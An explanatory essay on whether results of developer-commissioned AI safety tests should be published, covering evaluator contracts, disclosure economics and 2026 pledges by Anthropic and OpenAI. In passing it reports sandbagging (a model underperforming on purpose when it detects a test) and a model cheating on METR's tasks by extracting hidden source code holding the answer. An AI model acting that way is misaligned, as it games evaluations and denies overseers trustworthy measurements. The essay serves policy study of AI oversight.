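# Should the results of privately commissioned tests of AI products be published?

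## What a commissioned test is and who controls its results

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually test a new model before they release it, and they often ask outside organisations to run some of the tests. Most of these tests are behavioural, which means they examine what a model does or what someone can make it do, rather than its code or training data. Testers may ask the model a long set of questions about virology, or have it try to break into a practice computer system. They may also compare how well one group of people does a task with the model's help and how well another does it with only internet search. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers all of these methods ("frontier" systems are the most capable of their day).

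In a commissioned test, the developer arranges for an outside organisation, the evaluator, to test its product, and usually pays for the work. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its evaluators payment that never depends on the result, and some decline it. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, takes no payment for its evaluations, only access to the models and free use of them.

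Suppose a developer pays for a confidential test a month before a launch, and the test finds that, with some coaxing, the model gives a novice real help towards growing a dangerous virus. The developer's safety staff will hear of the result. Whether the board, a regulator, the businesses that plan to build on the model or the public will hear of it depends mostly on what the developer and evaluator agreed beforehand. Some recent laws limit their freedom to decide this, but safety testing still depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

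### From the order to the system card

The developer first decides whether to order a test, what it should cover, and who should run it. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among its members, large developers bring in evaluators "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer judges when that is. A developer that suspects its model is good at hacking can order a biology test instead, or wait for a version that it expects to do well. Choosing tests, evaluators and dates to make favourable results more likely is selective commissioning. It can prevent unfavourable information from ever being produced, so there is no bad report to suppress. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn of this effect where reviews happen only at the developer's discretion.

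Developers sometimes commission no independent test. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, xAI said it had commissioned none for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. When a developer does commission a test, it may cover little. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for finding out how dangerous one of its models could become in the wrong hands. The review's scope was "intentionally narrow", and OpenAI wrote the guidelines that set it.

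Next the two sides sign a confidentiality agreement, without which a developer would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased model. The agreement can cover the developer's secrets, the evaluator's findings and even the fact that a test is under way. METR (2026) shares the developer's name, the model's capabilities and the dates of the test only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Its staff guidance counts confirming that METR has *no* access to a particular model as a slip, because listeners can work out by elimination which models it does have. These precautions protect a developer's launch plans, but they also mean that if nothing is published later, outsiders don't know there was a test to ask about. Zhipu AI told the Future of Life Institute that it preferred not to name its evaluators, and Google DeepMind frequently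 mentions outside testing without naming the testers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

The evaluator then gets access, normally through an API, a remote connection that lets it send requests to the model without holding a copy. What it can find depends on the version it tests. The ordinary product has filters that block dangerous requests, while a version without them shows what the model could do for someone who got past the filters. Some evaluators also see the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. OpenAI acknowledges that some cases of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose because it detects a test, might show up only there. An evaluator without those notes could therefore miss sandbagging and report in good faith that it found nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists more mundane obstacles: very low request limits, software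 faults that appear only after hours of testing, and model updates that invalidate earlier results.

Evaluators also have little time. UK AISI allows a few days for purely automated tests and several weeks for the deepest work with human experts. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the durations that evaluators and developers have disclosed. METR had three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It reached preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, spent eight days testing GPT-5.5 the following year. If an unexpected result appears in the last few days of a test, evaluators will probably not have time to re-examine it before the launch.

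The evaluator also has to turn raw results into a conclusion, and a single choice about how to do so can change that conclusion greatly. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, and a reader given any one of them alone would be misinformed.

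The evaluator's private report goes to the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that a warning may stay with the team whose work it criticises unless the report also reaches others in the company. METR's 17 recommendations from its 2025 review went to both OpenAI's researchers and the company's Safety Advisory Group.

If the evaluator wants to publish, the developer usually reviews the draft too. Its role may be limited to correcting factual errors and requesting redactions (the removal of particular passages), or it may have editorial control, the power to decide what a report concludes and whether it appears. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which kind of review took place. METR says that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report changed no conclusions, although OpenAI had the legal right to block those that rested on non-public information. Evaluators also hold back voluntarily.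 METR depends on good relations with the companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that this influenced its judgement, for instance in setting a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Some supporting detail was removed from that report without a note saying so.

The developer then decides whether to add safeguards and test again, postpone the launch, or go ahead with it. Everyone should want the model repaired, but a repair makes the record harder to interpret, because the bad result now belongs to a version that nobody will use. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed scheme for reporting tests, would have evaluators state whether anyone had tested earlier versions without reporting it, and whether the published results come from a version other than the released one. Without such a rule, a developer can truthfully publish only the clean second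 result, and readers never learn how bad the first one was or how much of the problem the repair covered.

Finally, the developer publishes a system card with the model, describing its tests and safeguards (some developers call this a "model card"). The developer may give the test a page there, a paragraph, or no mention. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it publishes excerpts agreed with the evaluator but has the final say over the content. Publishing the favourable results and withholding the others is called selective publication.

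### Who orders a test

Developers run most tests in-house. Their own staff know the system best and can examine any version of it, and the results stay inside the company unless it chooses to release them. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) regards outside research as essential so that companies do not judge their own products. A commissioned test brings in an outsider's methods and judgement, but the developer still decides what to commission, what access to give the tester and, often, whether to publish the results.

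Government tests give the testing agency some of that control. UK AISI chooses which risks to examine and can draw on secret knowledge about threats to national security. A developer that lets such an agency test an unreleased model cannot keep a bad result from the government, though the public may still not learn of it. After its first year of work, UK AISI cautioned that the science was too young for a good result on any outside test to certify a system as safe.

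In an uninvited test, outsiders examine a product that is already on the market, without a commission, and publish what they like. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports and marks three of them "No company involvement", all on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Uninvited testers generally see only what any user sees, and only after the launch. They also face legal risk. Stanford HAI found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation and that company policies often discourage it. So uninvited tests cannot replace commissioned ones. Before a model's release, outsiders learn almost nothing about it without the developer's consent.

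### How much comes out, and to whom

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure for embedded assessments, in which outside staff work with employee-like access to a developer's systems, documents and people. The same levels fit any commissioned test.

| Level | What the public learns | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a test took place | Everything |
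| Statement that a review occurred | The developer, the purpose and the dates | All findings |
| Summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Most of the supporting evidence |
| Detailed report | The same, with methods, evidence and unresolved questions | Redacted passages |

Publishing nothing exposes no secrets and may make developers more willing to give evaluators access, but it puts no public pressure on anyone to fix a fault. If the only thing published is a statement that a review occurred, readers may mistake the developer's participation for a pass. Summaries take less work to prepare than detailed reports and reveal less, but they can lead to disputes over what to include. For instance, a developer might want to leave out a near miss because it did no harm, even though it exposed a serious weakness. A detailed report lets readers separate well-supported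 conclusions from tentative ones, but it takes longer to clear for publication and is more likely to reveal something that an attacker or competitor could use.

An agreement can also contain an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as the test's purpose and dates are made public. If the result is bad, a developer that promised a detailed report can therefore publish only a bare statement of those facts.

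Two paragraphs written by the evaluator may be more useful than several pages written by the developer. The options in the Future of Life Institute survey ranged from evaluators publishing without the company's approval, to the company committing in advance to publish the evaluator's text unredacted, to the company writing its own summary or keeping the findings internal.

Others may receive more than the general public does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic's policy promised summaries to the public and results to government bodies, its staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. A regulator may be able to investigate or order a repair. For the most serious cases, Charnock and colleagues describe a largely unredacted report to government.

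Business customers are an easily forgotten audience for test results. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that deploy it. A bank that builds an advice service on a model needs to know how often the model misleads people, but not the details of a virology test. The order in which these audiences learn the results also matters, because a board that learns of a bad result after the launch can no longer postpone the launch.

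### What each side wants to protect

Evaluators with deep access see many of a developer's trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as examples of what the company cannot make public. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they are concerned about trade secrets.

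Security is another concern, and evaluators share it, because publishing the exact prompts that got around a safeguard would help the next attacker. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for maximum transparency by default, but according to UK AISI, even the Canadian institute would withhold sensitive test data on weapons and hacking, as well as methods for defeating safeguards. Evaluators also have reason to keep their questions private, because a developer that trains a model on them, deliberately or not, ruins the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders cannot fully trust an evaluation if the evaluator lacks privacy from the developer.

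Confidentiality also encourages candour. Charnock and colleagues see a risk that employees will censor themselves in front of evaluators, and that developers will withhold incident reports and board minutes because a court could later order their disclosure. A developer that expects publication may also order fewer tests.

People who use a model or build on it want to know something about its faults before they choose it. They also want to compare models, but scores are hard to compare unless readers know how each evaluator worked and what it had access to. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore calls for openness about methods, access and terms as well as findings, and for evaluators to keep full editorial control. Publication also matters for accountability, because a developer that knows of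 a danger and releases the model anyway has made a decision on other people's behalf, and they can hardly object to a decision they never hear about.

These interests conflict less often than it may seem. In the virus example, the evaluator could report that the model gave novices substantial help, and whether the developer has fixed the problem, without publishing any prompts or revealing anything about training. This would hurt the developer's reputation and perhaps its sales, but it would not reveal trade secrets. The case is harder when the developer has not yet fixed a weakness, because attackers can learn where to try just from hearing that a safeguard fails. That is a good reason to tell a regulator first and the public once the fix works.

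## What readers can infer when a company says nothing

Suppose a developer releases a model with a system card that does not mention biology. The developer may have left out an evaluator's finding that the model helps novices grow viruses. It may also never have ordered a biology test, or it may keep all such results private, whether good or bad. Economists have studied this kind of silence since about 1980, mostly with consumer goods and company shares in mind. In their models, the conclusion a reader should draw depends above all on whether the reader knows that a result exists.

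### Unravelling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples and know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that a seller who promises nothing has an empty box.

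The argument also works for a group of sellers. Suppose many developers have each had a model tested, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If none publishes, readers assume that each model is average, at 0.5, so every developer with a higher score gains by publishing. Once they have published, the average among the rest is 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 gains by publishing, and then everyone above 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends when all but the worst have published, and readers can infer the worst score. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than disclose everything.

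A law that requires disclosure therefore adds nothing if publishing and checking a result cost nothing. Grossman thought such a law could even do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits would bury the important facts under irrelevant ones. But the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and Grossman advised readers to treat the policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

In many real markets, sellers do keep quiet. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, gives the example of restaurants, which usually did not show customers their hygiene reports until a law required it. The review lists eight assumptions behind unravelling, and several of them fit AI developers badly.

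Inferring a bad result from a company's silence assumes that quality runs along a single scale. But a high score on a hacking test may alarm a regulator and attract a security firm that wants to find holes in its own network, so readers will not agree on which result is the worst. The inference also assumes that sellers can prove what they say. An evaluator's own report can supply that proof, but "our model is safe" is more like Grossman's example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Nobody can check that claim, because "best" has no exact meaning.

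Publishing test results can also do harm when the details would help an attacker or a competitor. Dranove and Jin explain that in this case only sellers above some level of quality publish, so a developer may keep a middling result private for innocent reasons. But a developer can usually state the main finding without the sensitive details, and if it withholds even that, the innocent explanation is less plausible.

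Perhaps the most serious mismatch between these economic models and AI is in who bears the harm. In the models, sellers publish because buyers would otherwise pay them less. A bank has good reason to pay less for an AI system that might mislead its customers, but much less reason to care whether the system could help a stranger grow a virus, since most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer. Unravelling should therefore work better for tests of reliability than for tests of catastrophic misuse, where the public has the most at stake.

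Readers also have to know what to worry about. Grossman noted that buyers can ask about a few specific facts, but that a disclosure law appears to have benefits where a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modelled a monopolist some of whose customers are unaware that the product might have a bad effect. The more of these customers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose. The firm discloses more if it can inform the aware customers without informing the others. A developer that shows test results to large business customers under a confidentiality agreement is in a similar position.

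### When readers do not know whether there was a test

Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but readers of a system card often don't know whether a test was run, because a confidentiality agreement can hide its existence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts when doing so would not hurt the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors are unsure whether the manager has a forecast. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) develops this idea. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager has bad news or no news, so managers publish only part of what they know. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a staff paper at the US Federal Trade Commission, had already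 applied similar reasoning to product tests that are sometimes inconclusive.

A small example shows how much a developer can hide. Quality is again equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. A test result exists with probability p, and only the developer knows whether it does. A developer without a result cannot prove that it has none. Readers know p and understand the developer's motives. When a developer is silent, readers assume that its quality is t. The developer therefore publishes a result above t and withholds one below t.

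To find t, readers average over everyone who is silent. Untested developers make up a share 1−p of the total, and their average quality is 1/2. Developers that are hiding a result make up a share p·t, and their average quality is t/2. This gives

t = [(1−p)·(1/2) + p·t·(t/2)] / [(1−p) + p·t],

which rearranges to

p·t²/2 + (1−p)·t − (1−p)/2 = 0.

If the probability p that a test exists is 0.5, the threshold t is about 0.41, so developers hide the worst 41% of results. Readers start with an estimate of 0.5 for a silent developer, lower it to 0.417 once the better results are published, and then to 0.414, where it settles. It stays that high because some silent developers have no test result to hide. At p = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 0.24.

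| Chance that a test exists (p) | Threshold for publication (t) | Share of developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Readers judge silent developers correctly on average but misjudge nearly every one. At p = 0.5, developers who withhold poor results have an average quality of 0.21, but readers rate them at 0.41. Untested developers average 0.5 but are also rated at 0.41, because others conceal poor results. Golding also found that firms publish more when buyers dislike uncertainty, because such buyers rate silent firms lower. A hospital choosing a model would presumably put more pressure on developers to publish than a hobbyist would.

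Of these models, this one probably best fits AI developers. It also suggests that silence is stronger evidence about some tests than others. When a large developer has published biology results for its last three models and omits them for the fourth, p is close to 1 and the omission is a bad sign. When a developer has never mentioned testing whether its chatbot flatters unstable users, p might be anything, and silence is weak evidence. The model assumes that readers know p and the spread of quality. For AI they have to guess both, and a developer gains if their guess for p is too low.

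Publishing only the fact that a test took place would let readers know which developers had a result. Unravelling could then begin among those developers, and readers would return to the fair estimate of 0.5 for the untested ones. This is the theoretical case for a test registry, which drug regulators adopted for clinical trials (a later section describes how that went). The same reasoning suggests that an alert reader should treat a developer's use of an exit clause as bad news, though a less alert reader may still read a bare statement that a test took place as a pass.

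A developer could also try to earn a reputation for publishing everything. In the example with p = 0.5, revealing bad results lowers its average valuation by about 0.04. If readers believe the policy, the developer gains exactly as much back, because they value it at 0.5 rather than 0.41 when it truly has no result. But the loss comes first, and each new bad result tempts the developer to claim that there was no test. Golding doubted that reputation would bring out all the information unless contracts ran for many periods. Buyers can judge a firm's honesty only from how often it says it has no result and how its products turn out.

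### Picking the best of several tests

So far each developer has had at most one result. A developer that can order several tests can choose which results to publish, which helps it especially if the tests are noisy, meaning that the same model might pass one day and fail the next. A mediocre model that passes a certain test 30% of the time has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of failing five independent tests in a row, so it passes at least one of them about 83% of the time. The developer can then truthfully announce a pass without mentioning any failures.

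How strongly a pass suggests that a model is sound depends on how many tests the developer took. Suppose a sound model passes a test 90% of the time and a mediocre one 30% of the time, and a reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be either. If the developer took only one test, a pass raises the probability that the model is sound to 75%. If the developer took five and would have announced a pass on any of them, the probability rises only to about 55%. A reader who doesn't know the number of tests can't tell which figure applies.

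Milgrom's second model of the salesman comes close to this problem. The buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's results, so the salesman reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. This protects the buyer because the buyer knows how many results there are. Milgrom suggested that it would be promising to study the case where nobody can verify how many results the salesman has, but did not pursue it. Private test runs on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, discussed in a later section, raised this problem.

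The 83% figure assumes that the tests are independent. If a model has a consistent fault, five similar tests will probably all find it, so repeating the test helps the developer little. Varying the conditions helps more, for example by submitting slightly different versions of the model or hiring evaluators who use different methods. Dranove and Jin describe the same danger with credit ratings (discussed in a later section). When issuers shop around and publish selectively, the published ratings can be biased even if every agency's estimate is unbiased.

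A developer may also influence what kind of test it takes. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who do not know the quality of their product and can choose both the test and whether to publish the result. Simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market. A regulator could leave buyers better informed and reduce wasteful testing by raising the standard for a pass. For AI, this is a reason to check where the danger threshold was set before giving much weight to a developer's statement that a model stayed below it.

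### Whether a duty to publish would stop the tests

The obvious remedy is to require companies to publish whatever they find. The best argument against this is that they would then find out less. Dranove and Jin trace the argument to Matthews and Postlewaite's *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984), among others. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose any it found.

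If a developer's income rises and falls in step with readers' estimate of its quality, then in the example with p = 0.5 an untested developer gets 0.41 when there is no duty to publish. A tested developer publishes good results and hides bad ones, and gets 0.59 on average, so a test is worth about 0.17 to it. Under a duty, readers can take silence as proof that there was no test, so an untested developer gets 0.5. A tested developer must publish whatever it finds, and also averages 0.5. The test is now worth nothing to the developer, because the duty removes both the option to hide bad results and the suspicion that lowered an untested developer's income. A developer that cared only about this income would not pay for a test.

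Polinsky and Shavell worked this out in a fuller model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). Each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does. Buyers know the general spread of harms but not whether a particular firm has tested its product. In this model, a test has some value to a firm even when it must disclose the results, because knowing the harm lets it set a better price. That value is lower than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. With a straight-line demand curve, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth exactly half as much to the firm as the information is worth to society.

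Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better. A duty to disclose gives buyers the bad news and stops them from being too suspicious of firms that know nothing. Voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, and some of them will discover and publish good news that buyers would otherwise miss. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for when one benefit outweighs the other. Their result challenges the assumption that a duty must help, but it doesn't justify secrecy. In their model, the benefit of the extra tests comes entirely from favourable results.

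Other work is more critical of voluntary disclosure. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that it gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Buyers in that model, however, may need the freedom to keep silent, as when a mining company surveys land before making an offer. Golding likewise found that firms under voluntary disclosure never test too little and may test too much. In the numerical example, a developer would spend up to 0.17 on a test that only moved income from other developers to itself.

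Shavell's conclusion is weaker for AI, because developers test in-house first and so know more than buyers before any outside test. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate, a duty to disclose no longer gives the best possible outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. For example, a developer whose staff have seen its model give worrying answers about viruses is the most likely to skip an outside biology test if it would have to publish the result.

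In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms use a test to set prices and inform buyers, but never to repair the product. An AI developer can add safeguards before launch, so even an unpublished test may protect the public, and losing a test does more harm than in the model. Being able to fix the product also gives developers reasons to test that a duty to publish would not remove: they want to avoid a disaster, keep their business customers and satisfy their own safety policies. Such a duty would probably have little effect on the tests that a developer needs anyway. It is more likely to discourage optional outside tests, particularly if the developer can run something similar in-house. A duty that covered only commissioned tests would encourage developers to make that switch, and the public would lose the outsider's judgement as well as the result.

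The effect of disclosure rules also depends on liability law. Polinsky and Shavell show that if a firm must compensate buyers for all harm regardless of fault, buyers need not care about the risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. If the firm is liable only for carelessness, the original dilemma returns. The first result gives little reassurance in the virus case, because most victims are not customers and no company could compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic.

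A duty to publish also needs enforcement, and heavier penalties can backfire. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied sellers who must pay damages to buyers if they are caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. As the damages or the chance of being caught rose, sellers disclosed less often. This is plausibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller is silent. A fine paid to the state would not compensate buyers, so it would not raise prices in this way. Offenders should be easier to catch when tests are commissioned than when they are done in-house, because a second organisation knows the test took place.

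### If testing is compulsory

The objection about lost tests is much weaker if developers have to test. Polinsky and Shavell themselves say that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should require them to disclose what they learn. In the threshold model, compulsory testing would push p towards 1 and t towards 0, so readers could again infer the worst result from silence, even without a duty to publish. But p and t would not quite reach those values, because some tests are inconclusive, as METR's time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol was, and a developer with a bad result could falsely claim that its test was inconclusive too.

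Golding found that compulsory testing gives firms a reason to improve their products, but makes society better off only if the improvement is worth more than the tests cost. Regulators also have to specify what the tests must cover, and they know less than the firms do. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for the toxicity of the smoke. An AI law could have similar gaps. If it requires a biology test but lets the developer choose the version of the model, the evaluator and the number of days, the developer can still arrange a reassuring result.

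## Contracts between AI developers and evaluators, 2025–2026

Where no law determines who may publish a test result, the contract between the developer and the evaluator does. Outsiders rarely see these contracts. At least one of OpenAI's makes its terms confidential, so an evaluator that signs it cannot tell readers what it agreed to. In November 2025, OpenAI released a few illustrative excerpts in an appendix to its post on external testing. They seem to come from more than one agreement, since some clauses bind a "Supplier" and others a "Researcher", so the more generous clauses may not apply to an evaluator bound by the stricter ones.

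### OpenAI's clauses

The publication clause lets an evaluator use its results for research, teaching and academic papers, as long as the use is not commercial and reveals nothing confidential without advance permission. The evaluator must also submit the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publication. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and cites several reports published after such reviews, including METR's on GPT-5 and one on the o1 model by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. But the clause as printed does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds or set a deadline for an answer. OpenAI could refuse a report because it disliked the conclusion, or leave the request unanswered until after the launch, without breaking any term in the excerpt.

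The definition of confidential information covers whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology, as well as the evaluator's own work for the company. It also covers the outputs of unreleased models and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using one. If a biosecurity group writes its own questions, recruits its own novices and measures how much an unreleased model helps them to grow a virus, the result is OpenAI's confidential information, even though OpenAI contributed nothing to the method. A launch can lift the restriction on unreleased models, which depends on whether the model is public on the date when the evaluator proposes to publish. The evaluator still needs OpenAI's approval.

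The usual exceptions cover information that is already public or that the evaluator obtained elsewhere. One excerpt also permits disclosures required by law or court order, if the evaluator tries to keep them narrow and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts permits an evaluator to warn a government on its own initiative. If OpenAI's staff ignored the finding about viruses, the biosecurity group would need the company's consent to tell a health ministry, unless some law required or protected the warning.

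The excerpt that mentions researchers also ends the duty of confidentiality two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must keep for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. A training method easily qualifies, but a finding such as "the model gave novices substantial help" may not, since a competitor could hardly build anything with it. OpenAI might answer that rivals could learn from the finding what its methods can achieve. An evaluator that disagreed would have to publish and risk a lawsuit, and a small nonprofit that needs OpenAI's goodwill for its next test would probably keep quiet.

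Under this excerpt, researchers can publish non-commercial work on the version the general public uses without asking OpenAI first. Uninvited testers have roughly the same freedom without a contract.

OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on the result rules out a bonus for a pass. The payment may be cash or subsidised use of the model. But an evaluator may still hope for the next contract, and one that takes no money still needs access. (A later section looks at the evidence on how payment affects testers.)

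### When a bad result stays secret

Suppose an evaluator finds that version A of an unreleased model gives novices real help with growing a virus. If OpenAI releases version A anyway, the result no longer comes from an unreleased model, and the evaluator has a fair chance of getting permission to publish it. If OpenAI adds safeguards and releases the model as version B, version A still counts as unreleased, because the definition covers individual versions and snapshots of a model. The evaluator may get permission to publish the reassuring result for version B while the result for version A stays confidential.

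If OpenAI abandons the model, the supplier clauses keep the result confidential indefinitely. An evaluator with the researcher's terms could publish after two years, unless the result was a trade secret. By then the company will probably have released several stronger models, and few people will care about the warning.

Under these terms, alarming results are therefore more likely to stay hidden than mildly bad ones, because they are more likely to make a developer repair or abandon the model. A developer can fairly reply that a model does no harm if nobody can use it, and that it would hesitate to let outsiders test rough early versions if every fault became public. This seems right for ordinary faults but is less convincing for the virus finding, because developers use unreleased models internally and a competitor may be about to launch a similar model without having run the same test.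 A confidential report to a government would solve much of this problem, but the excerpts don't provide for one.

In early 2026, METR piloted an arrangement that did not depend on a launch. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR wrote a private report for each company. It then wrote a single public report, which could include only the non-public information that the companies had approved for disclosure. Because the exercise assessed companies rather than particular products, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, keeping a model unreleased did not by itself exclude it from assessment.

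### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that committed the company to embedded assessment. Reuters reported that Amodei said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic in giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both companies also signed a White House accord on outside evaluation, which a later section covers.

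As worded, the pledges were a large change from the 2025 clause, which required OpenAI's approval for every publication. But "key findings" could mean only a verdict, such as "the risk is low", or it could include the evidence. A company could remove most of the evidence, leave every verdict unchanged and arguably still keep Amodei's promise, though readers could not check the verdicts. The pledges also had little practical force until someone wrote them into contracts.

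### What the companies asked for in October

Those contracts were still under negotiation on 13 October, when Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Its main sources were two unnamed people who knew about the talks. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. So for some weeks after the pledges, the companies were privately asking for roughly the control they had publicly said evaluators should be free of.

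The companies' main worry was that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. Reuters learned of two possible precautions. Company employees might observe the evaluators at work, or evaluators embedded at one company might have to stay away from the others while they worked there. Both would probably protect secrets but weaken the assessment. Employees are less likely to admit a problem to an evaluator while a colleague listens. A ban on working at two companies at once would make it harder to compare them and leave each evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

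Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, details of a developer's spending on each stage of training might help a competitor copy the model, but they might also show whether the developer skimped on safety training. The developer and the evaluator can therefore disagree in good faith about whether to redact them. A bad report could also cost the companies money, because they were seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings.

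Neither company denied the story outright. According to Stan, Anthropic replied that the story did not describe all of its work with evaluators. Evaluators that Anthropic has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. New evaluators need the company's approval for their reports until they are more familiar with its models. This requirement makes some sense, because new evaluators are more likely to misread a result or accidentally reveal a secret. But a right to correct errors and remove secrets would be enough to deal with both problems, without a right to withhold approval.

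OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. This seems to conflict with the 2025 excerpt, which requires written approval before any publication, unless OpenAI had changed its terms or was speaking only about the new embedded assessments. OpenAI also held a partial veto over METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report.

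Reuters also saw a contract with much looser terms. According to its text, the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Stan does not name those laboratories. If the description is accurate, at least some developers accept far less control than Anthropic and OpenAI sought.

### Anthropic's terms for METR and for newer evaluators

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a passage belongs to one of them.

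Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what information a narrow investigation needs, and the evaluator can publish only with Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may ask them to remove information in specified categories, and they may publish their opinion on whether the removal was reasonable. METR is in the top tier, which adds much deeper access but no further publication rights.

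The METR team can use most of the tools and systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture (internal design) of its models. It argues that leaking the architecture would do a lot of damage and that the architecture seldom matters for judging risk, but it will consider exceptions where it does. The contract also separates the team's six members from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR already sorted its information into six levels of confidentiality. The separation addresses the fear of leaks to rivals without barring METR as a whole from working for other companies, but it also prevents most of METR's own experts from checking the team's reasoning against the full evidence.

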